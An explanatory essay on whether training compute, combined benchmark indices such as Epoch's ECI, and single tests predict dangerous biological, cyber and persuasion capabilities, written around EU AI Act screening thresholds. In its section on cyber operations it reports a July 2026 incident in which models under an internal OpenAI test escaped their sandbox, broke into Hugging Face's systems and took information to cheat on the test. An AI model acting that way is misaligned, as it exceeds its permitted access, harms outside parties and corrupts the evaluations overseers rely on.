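# Whether general capability indicators predict domain-specific AI hazards

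## What counts as a general capability indicator, and what would it have to predict?

A general capability indicator measures how able an AI model is overall, rather than in any one subject. Examples include the amount of computation used to train the model and a single score combined from many tests. Regulators and AI companies use these indicators to decide which models to examine more closely. They assume that a model that is strong in general is more likely to be strong at the few things that could help somebody do serious harm, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a power grid's computers.

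The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, has to rely on that assumption or find something better. When a developer releases a new model, the Office knows how much computation the training took and where the model stands on a public index, but not whether the model can help a person work with pathogens. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Office can demand documents and carry out its own evaluation if they fall short. But its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Developers' own results are of limited help because, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, companies use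 different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their biological evaluations hard to compare. In February the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen it to develop new tests for biological threats, but somebody will still have to decide which models to test.

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) proposed limiting the evaluation effort by testing models in two stages. Every model first takes a fairly cheap set of general tests. Models above a cut-off go on to expensive tests for particular dangers, and models below it are mostly exempt. The first stage is a screening trigger, meaning that it determines which models get the full evaluation, not whether any of them is dangerous. It also includes quick checks for manipulation and loss of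 control, but none for pathogens or hacking. For those two, the general score alone determines whether a model gets the expensive tests, unless the model is meant for a sensitive field. Vanschoren concedes that a general reasoning test might not reveal that a model can put together dangerous biological information.

### Three kinds of indicator

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a crude measure, but Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it is currently the most suitable metric for finding the models that deserve oversight. It correlates with capabilities and risks, it can be counted, outsiders can verify it, and it is available before there is a finished model to test.

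A combined index is built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 41 of them into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using models that were tested on several benchmarks to work out which ones are harder. Each model gets one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The calculation uses only benchmark results, not compute or release dates. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test because it aims to measure a broad underlying ability rather than specific skills. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed a similar index for the EU, which takes a weighted score from a set of benchmarks and places the cut-off at the level of a reference model. They used GPT-4o in their worked example but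 left the actual choice to the authorities.

The third kind is a single general test, which can be an exam in many subjects, such as MMLU-Pro, or a time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR defines its time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that an AI agent completes on its own half the time. Epoch AI estimated that when the ECI launched, five points on the index corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's figure, so the two were measuring much the same thing. Single tests are easy to understand, but once the leading models all score near the maximum, the test is saturated and no longer separates them. The same happens near zero when a test is too hard for every model. A combined index can remain useful after some of its component tests saturate, which is a large part of the reason for having one.

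### The chain from compute to harm

None of these numbers measures danger. Between a FLOP count and a dead person there are several steps:

training compute → general ability → ability in a hazardous domain → uplift for a real person → harm

*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act states that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities", and so counts a model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) more cautiously describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as a very imperfect one because it is less directly related to risk.

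On the whole, models trained with more compute have had more general ability. But ability also depends heavily on the quality of the training data, which, as Hobbhahn and colleagues point out, a FLOP count does not measure, so two models trained with the same compute can differ considerably in ability.

A screening trigger depends most on the assumption that general ability predicts ability in a hazardous domain. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low index scores even when they are very capable in their own field. An attacker may need only a narrow skill. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that many harmful outcomes do not require broad excellence, and that a narrow capability can matter a great deal when it works through a powerful interface. General scores can also overstate a model's ability if developers have tuned it for well-known benchmarks.

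Testing a hazardous domain directly has its own problems and does not settle the matter. The best-known such test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), asks questions about biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. As *The LLM Mirage* (2026) notes, it mainly measures knowledge, not whether a model can carry out a procedure. A low score may also mean only that the testers put little effort into elicitation, which is the work of getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, further training and more running time. Results vary a lot with elicitation, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

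Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other means available, so it depends on both the person and the alternatives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* found that its members' biology thresholds were mostly variations on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. As of May 2025, however, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023, while OpenAI compared its own with the tools available in 2021, so the same model could give more uplift by one company's definition than by the other's.

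*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares two results that show how loose the link between test performance and uplift can be. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If one in ten people succeeded unaided, 4.7 times the odds would mean about one in three.) In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a sequence of lab tasks. Both results can be true because writing a procedure and getting it to work at a bench take different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns more generally that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict laboratory performance. However, the laboratory trial used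 models from the middle of 2025, and a non-significant result in a trial of that size leaves room for a modest effect.

Uplift becomes harm only if somebody uses it and nothing stops them. Koessler and colleagues list the relevant factors as the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and how well society has prepared. CSIS describes a gate, the point where a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor, and a ladder the actor climbs to reach it, whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. AI can add rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment well adds a rung of knowledge but supplies no centrifuges. The same explanation might be worth more to a state programme that already has them.

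Capability, uplift and risk are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Capability is a property of a model, while uplift depends on both the model and the particular person using it. Risk, which Koessler and colleagues define as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity, also depends on all the other circumstances that affect the harm. They therefore recommend different uses for each kind of threshold (a preset value that triggers some duty or precaution). They would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, and a capability threshold to decide when a developer must add safeguards, such as refusing certain requests, restricting access or guarding the model against theft. They think a threshold stated directly in terms of risk would be ideal, but that risk estimates are still too unreliable for this use.

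Errors add up along the chain. Suppose each of the four steps had an optimistic correlation of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. If the errors at different steps were unrelated, the correlation between compute and harm would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An indicator from later in the chain has fewer steps over which to lose accuracy, but it is usually slower and more expensive to get.

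### What "predict" can mean

People who claim that a general indicator predicts danger may mean that it ranks models correctly, so that the model with the higher general score is also better at virology, for example. They may instead mean that it can be used to forecast when models will reach some dangerous level, or that it can identify a model that has reached that level. The AI Office needs this last kind of prediction when it assesses a new model.

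Ranking models is the easiest of these to get right. Hobbhahn and colleagues build their score on evidence that the order of models on one benchmark tends to carry over to others. They are much less confident about forecasting, and call the prediction of capability from scaling trends "still elusive". This is partly because the trend looks different on different scales. The ECI rises in a roughly straight line, while time horizons grow exponentially. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these are essentially the same trend with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither really measures capability. The EU score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose flags models whose general capability is at the level of the frontier, and does not test for dangerous capabilities involving pathogens.

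A hypothetical example shows how much ranking models can differ from flagging the dangerous ones. Four models each have a general score and a score on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The example assumes experts have agreed that a virology score of 60 is the danger threshold.

| Model | General score | Virology score | Over the danger line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 120 | 20 | No |
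| Birch | 138 | 63 | Yes |
| Cedar | 141 | 56 | No |
| Dogwood | 155 | 80 | Yes |

The general score works very well for ranking. It puts five of the six possible pairs in the right order, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.97. It also works decently as a forecast. A straight line fitted to the four points crosses 60 at a general score of about 142, but a model actually reached 60 at 138. If the best general score rises by 15 points a year, the forecast is about three months late, which is accurate enough for planning a budget.

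If the regulator used 142 as the trigger for a full biological evaluation, only Dogwood would be tested, and Birch, which is also dangerous, would be missed. No cut-off sorts these four models correctly, because any cut-off low enough to catch Birch also catches Cedar, which is not dangerous. That is tolerable for a screening trigger, since a cut-off of 130 would catch both dangerous models and waste one evaluation. But the regulator could identify 130 as the right cut-off only by looking at the virology scores, and the trigger was meant to avoid having to measure those for every model.

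Perfect ranking would not fix the flag either. If we swapped the virology scores of Birch and Cedar, the two columns would agree completely on the order, but a regulator who had settled on 150 in advance would still miss Cedar. A ranking doesn't show the point at which models become dangerous, so that threshold has to come from somewhere else.

### Why biology, cyber and persuasion

The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act names four risks that developers must always assess, which Vanschoren lists as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control depends partly on what a model tends to do, which no measure of ability could determine. Biology, cyber operations and persuasion are better test cases for a general indicator because one can at least ask how good a model is at each. They also lead to harm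 in very different ways.

In biology, causing harm also takes physical work. Someone has to obtain materials, get access to a laboratory and make organisms do what is intended, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that information alone may not be enough to overcome those obstacles. The last two steps of the chain are therefore only loosely connected. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that, for this reason, the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds substantial uncertainty about how much models' biological abilities raise real-world risk.

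Cyber operations have hardly any such gap, since the whole attack can take place in software. A model with a terminal and a network connection can carry out the attack itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as CSIS relates it, the models used a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody had asked for a break-in, so there was no attacker for the models to help, and the step in the chain above called uplift for a real person did not occur.

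People differ in how they respond to persuasion. A model can produce propaganda in any quantity, but CSIS notes that political influence also requires an audience and a presence on the platforms that audience uses. Vanschoren describes cyber evaluation as quite mature and the evaluation of manipulation as being in its early stages. One example in that study is an OpenAI test in which an AI tries to talk another AI into handing over money, and it is far from clear what a high score would imply about a human target.

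## What does training compute say about dangerous abilities?

Training compute is the link in the chain furthest from harm, but it is also the one a regulator can know earliest. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations performed per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

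Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The two models would have almost the same abilities, including dangerous ones.

Outsiders who don't know those two numbers can instead multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 100,000 of them would pass 10²⁵ in less than four days, although real training runs never reach full speed. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train its newest flagship model, in its largest run so far.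 That isn't enough to calculate a FLOP figure without the type of chip and the length of the run. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public estimate, beyond guesswork, for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Mythos or any other leading closed model of the year. Compute is easy to count for the developer, and for a regulator who can make the developer report it, but everyone else mostly has to guess.

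### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's argument starts from loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls predictably as developers add compute, a pattern known as a scaling law, and models with lower loss tend to do better at real tasks. More capable models are more useful to an attacker, and more people rely on them. Because each of these connections is loose, Heim and Koessler rate compute's correlation with risk as only medium, and the correlation for capability tests as medium to high.

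Heim and Koessler prefer compute as the first filter for practical reasons. A developer can stay under a benchmark threshold by choosing convenient tests or making the model underperform on purpose, but a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model. Cloud providers can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Developers can estimate compute before training, so a regulator can require protection against theft during the run. Heim and Koessler also estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

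When training compute serves as a first filter and crossing the threshold leads mainly to notification and testing, a false alarm does little harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this point about registration duties, where a badly placed threshold means some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody looks more closely at a model that falls below the threshold. A first filter can therefore tolerate many false alarms but very few misses, so the important question about compute is how often it misses dangerous models.

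### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks that compute thresholds will often miss dangerous models. She led AI developer Cohere's research lab at the time, and the company turned her essay into a shorter primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Her main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

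These comparisons are weaker than they look because they count parameters, not FLOP. Training compute also depends on the amount of training text, so training a small model on far more text makes up part of the difference in compute. Still, the leaderboard trend is too steep to dismiss, and Hooker plausibly attributes it to better data and training techniques, which add ability but few or no operations.

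Hooker's second objection is that scaling laws don't show which abilities appear around 10²⁵ FLOP, which we would need to know to justify a threshold there. Scaling laws describe loss, and they often fit performance on particular tasks poorly. Hooker notes that code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) describes a well-known jump in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then rose suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady progress. That may be true, but all-or-nothing scoring is often the relevant measure for hazards, because an exploit that almost works gives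 an attacker no access.

Heim and Koessler concede nearly all of this, including that abilities can jump and that nobody knows exactly where the threshold belongs. They think Hooker raises relevant problems but neglects the purpose of thresholds, which is to decide which models get a closer look. A threshold can do that without a precise theory of what happens at 10²⁵, as long as dangerous models are rare below it.

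Hooker also objects that the rules define FLOP poorly. It was unclear, for instance, how to count FLOP for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, or for a product that chains several models together. More generally, she worries that developers will find ways around any measure that becomes a target. Heim and Koessler answer that the details of counting matter little when the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That answer works for models far above the threshold, but not for a model like the one in the example above, whose developer can choose which side of the threshold it falls on.

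Her own proposal is a moving threshold that would select the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures, including compute. This would adapt to progress without new legislation and give regulators a steady number of models to practise on. But it would select the same share however many of that year's models were dangerous. It also needs test scores, which exist only after the developer has trained the model, so regulators would lose the early notice that made compute attractive. Heim and Koessler mention a version that keeps the early notice by setting the threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run to date.

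### Cheaper routes to the same ability

A fixed compute threshold misses dangerous models more often the faster developers find ways to get the same ability with fewer training operations, and they have found several.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which algorithmic improvements were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about a 2.5-fold increase a year, for both image recognition and language models. Other estimates are threefold or sixfold a year, and some are much higher. According to a guide listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, better algorithms are the least understood driver of AI progress.

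The differences between these estimates matter a lot. Take an ability that today needs exactly 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Cost of that compute after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | about $1.1 million |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | about $780,000 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | about $190,000 |

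After two years, the compute needed for the ability is 9 times below the threshold if it falls threefold a year, and 36 times below if it falls sixfold. The costs in the table start from Heim and Koessler's $7 million and assume that chips get no cheaper. But Heim and Koessler report that computing per dollar doubles about every two years, so the costs after two years would be about half those shown, or roughly $400,000 and $100,000 in the last two rows. The yearly rates describe image recognition and language models in general, and the compute needed for virology or hacking may be falling faster or more slowly.

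As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of models with a given dangerous ability. It also catches more models that are no longer exceptional. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. According to Epoch AI, the first model that probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, and on current trends there would be around 30 by the start of 2027. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up with algorithms, which catches more and smaller developers, or raise it to keep the caseload manageable, which misses more dangerous models. Heim and Koessler recognize this dilemma and don't resolve it, though they point out that the threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve if society is getting better at defending itself.

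Reinforcement learning after pretraining weakened the link between training compute and ability more abruptly. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then have it attempt problems and reward successful attempts, which teaches it to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these techniques, which arrived around September 2024, let developers reach the same performance with roughly ten times less pretraining. In its example, spending on pretraining falls from $200 million to $20 million, while spending on later training stays at $2 million. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

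This is probably how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still got a better model for coding and search. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to stay on that trend. Ranking the two models by compute would have put the weaker one first, and a compute threshold set between them would have flagged only that one.

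Compute still mattered. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a scaling curve to eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, and used it to predict roughly how well GPT-4.5 would do. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the trend. More compute had improved ability about as much as before, but OpenAI had meanwhile found new methods that improved it at lower cost. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more compute than GPT-4.5 once those methods were mature, and OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest run ever fits that forecast.

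The growth of reasoning training undermines part of Heim and Koessler's advice. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually used about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. According to Epoch AI, reasoning training has grown so fast that it will soon make up much of the total, which a pretraining count would miss. Heim and Koessler also suggested that regulators set the threshold about one order of magnitude low, as a buffer against future improvements of this kind. Reasoning training arrived within months of their paper and was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, so the buffer would have covered it but left no room for the next improvement.

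Run-time computation is harder to cover with a threshold, because it happens after training and the user decides how much to use. A user can run a model for longer on a problem, or have it try a thousand times and keep the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in run-time computation is equivalent to about 0.7 orders of magnitude more pretraining computation. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold, and given 10,000 times the usual computation per task would gain the equivalent of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, and so perform like one trained with about 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP.

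That is an extreme case. Ord says that many techniques plateau, after which more running time adds nothing, and the rule describes an average over a limited range. Heim and Koessler likewise doubted that improvements after pretraining could let a model skip several generations. However, Ord reports that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model. An attacker may also need to solve only one problem, and could then afford to spend a great deal on it.

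The gains also vary by domain. Extra running time helps most with tasks that take people a long time and tasks whose answers can be checked objectively, as in programming and mathematics. Hacking fits both descriptions, since an exploit either works or fails within seconds. Testing a laboratory protocol takes days at a bench, and testing persuasion takes a human audience, so I expect run-time computation to weaken the link between training compute and dangerous abilities most in hacking. In biology, the link can weaken for a different reason. Hooker points out that a user can paste sensitive biological documents into a model that accepts very long inputs, giving it knowledge it never got from training.

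In all these cases, a fixed compute threshold misses models it should catch, and there is no simple fix. A rule that counted run-time compute would regulate how a model is used rather than the model itself. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long running times, but that would now cover many ordinary reasoning models.

### Borrowed compute

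Distillation lets one developer benefit from another's training compute. A strong "teacher" model writes answers, and a smaller "student" model learns from them. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes a student that is nearly as capable as its teacher but stays under 10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less compute, typically less than 1% of the amount used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

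Whether a compute threshold applies to the student model depends on which computation the regulator counts. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts synthetic data generation as well as training. Suppose the teacher model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The student has 20 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The teacher generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's total is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

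If the regulator also counted the teacher's training, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put the student over the threshold. But every small customer-service bot that learned from a frontier model would be over it too. Counting only the student's own training misses dangerous students, so neither method separates them from harmless ones.

How far open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, lag behind closed ones shows how soon ability spreads by all these routes together. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber a little higher, at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2,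 and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

These lags don't isolate the effect of more efficient training, because open developers also buy more chips. But they limit how much time a compute filter can give authorities to respond. If a threshold flags the first model with some hacking ability, they may have about half a year before people can download a model with a similar ability, possibly one trained with much less compute.

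### Was Claude Mythos on trend?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the model "right about on trend" for its size and computing power. If he is right, people might have been able to anticipate Mythos from its compute. Ball was not arguing for compute thresholds, though, and had earlier written a newsletter post about their fall.

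Nobody outside Anthropic can check the remark properly without a reliable compute figure. It is also unclear which trend he means. A model's general ability can match what its compute predicts even if the model is surprisingly capable in one domain. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. That report and the remark can both be true, just as GPT-3's loss fell smoothly while its arithmetic improved abruptly.

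Even if Ball is right about hacking as well, a fixed compute threshold would have been little use as an alarm. Developers had been passing 10²⁵ FLOP since about the time of GPT-4, in 2023, so Mythos would have been one more model on a growing list. To give a useful warning, someone would have had to predict that a run of this size would probably produce a model that finds and exploits serious vulnerabilities. That requires plotting the hacking scores of earlier models against their compute, using models built by similar methods, as the Llama 3 family was. Anthropic could draw such a curve before starting the run, but a regulator would need more than the FLOP count to do so.

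## How does one index summarise many benchmarks, and what does it lose?

A combined index skips the first step in the chain from compute to harm. It starts from the scores models get on tests, so better algorithms, reasoning training and distillation all count towards it if they raise those scores. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, rests on one formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The approach, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams.

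Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives values for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, the predicted score on ARC-AGI works out like this:

α(C − D) = 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966

exp(−0.966) ≈ 0.38

predicted score ≈ 1 / 1.38 ≈ 72%

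The same model should score only 59% on WeirdML, because the slope is shallower. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties and slopes in advance. Epoch AI estimates them all together, looking for the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. Most of the possible scores are missing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the combinations. Models with scores on several benchmarks make up for the gaps, as these figures from Epoch AI's 2025 data show:

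| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 7% | – | – | 95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – | 126 |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

Falcon-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can be compared through GPT-4o mini, which solved nearly all of the school maths problems in GSM8K and almost none of the competition problems in OTIS Mock AIME. OTIS Mock AIME must therefore be much harder, and GPT-5, which scored 87% on it, must be far ahead of Falcon-7B, which scored 7% on GSM8K. Scores close to 0% or 100% give a poor estimate of a model's capability, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

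Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The model's predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if they are all doubled and the slopes are halved. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 150 means only that a model is level with GPT-5.

A single number per model reproduces benchmark scores quite well. Ho and colleagues found that predictions based on it accounted for, on average, 81% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. This is a favourable test, because they had fitted the formula to those same scores. The index also matched METR's time horizons more closely than most single benchmarks did, accounting for 85% of the variation in them, against a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data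 to compare.

The errors can still be large for an individual model. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Opus 4.1 in its basic setting and an April preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash both have an ECI of 138.6. The formula therefore predicts the same OTIS Mock AIME score for both, but Claude scored 40% and Gemini scored 73%. OTIS Mock AIME is one of the tests used to calculate the index, and the predictions may be no more accurate for tests outside it.

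### How close scores come to one dimension

A single index makes sense only if most tests rank models in roughly the same order. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, where 1 means that two tests order the models identically and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Across 15 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. (One paragraph of the write-up reverses these two figures, but Epoch AI's newsletter confirms the order given here.) A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test. Part of this agreement comes from the spread of release dates, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

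Epoch AI also compared the ECI with the benchmarks it is built from. The median correlation was 0.90, which isn't surprising because the index is calculated from those benchmarks' scores. But the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, so on at least one ordinary benchmark the ECI was a poor guide to which models did better.

Factor analysis and its close relative, principal component analysis, estimate how many separate dimensions it takes to reproduce a table of scores. If one dimension does most of the work, researchers call it the general factor, after the "g" that psychologists find in human test results. In people it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. For AI models the figure is usually higher:

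- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half for the data behind the ECI, with a second dimension on the border of statistical significance.
- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts it at almost 70%, but finds up to three dimensions that are stronger than chance would produce.
- Krakauer gets 90%, though from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

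Krakauer also split the models by period, using four benchmarks. The first dimension's share peaked at 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. If this drop is real, general scores are becoming a worse summary while models are becoming more dangerous. But the last period contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor.

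The size of the general factor doesn't explain why it exists. Epoch AI's essay describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they rise together because customers want all of them.

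In the deep world, a model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at virology, whether or not anyone intends it, so a general score is a sound basis for hazard screening. In the contingent world, a model gets better at virology when somebody trains it on virology or something close to it. A general score could then rise for a year with little change in the hazard, or stay flat while a developer interested in biology raised the hazard.

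The essay leans slightly towards the contingent world because of that borderline second dimension. Models that score high on it are good at working through computer tasks on their own and comparatively weak at vision and mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not automatically make its models good at advanced mathematics. The essay calls this weak evidence and suggests a better test, which is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for follow the general factor.

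In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three tests that clinicians use on people and gave them to ten models. The results correlated positively with standard benchmarks, but also reflected abilities that those benchmarks miss. In a memory task with pictures of boxes, GPT-5 scored 0.63, and 0.99 once the researchers added a text description containing no new information. An unusual test can therefore follow the general trend and still expose a large weakness that the general score would not predict.

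### Where two statistical tests disagree

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, fixed the hypotheses and pass marks, then tested the single-index assumption in two ways on the same data. The data come from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model under the same conditions. They cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each consisting of one model at one effort setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customer procedures, and Zhu wanted to know whether these measure anything that a general score misses. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

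Zhu's structural test counts only the dimensions that each account for more variation than one would find in a table of random numbers of the same size. Each benchmark contributes one unit of variation, so there are 12 in all. The first dimension accounted for 9.53 units, or 79%. The second accounted for 0.91, well below the 1.57 that random data can reach. By this rule there is only one dimension, and the work benchmarks do not form a second.

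Zhu extracted three factors rather than one to measure how dominant the first was, because a single factor would by definition account for 100% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The first of the three accounted for 74.5%. About half of the variation between models on that factor was associated with their release dates (R² = 0.505).

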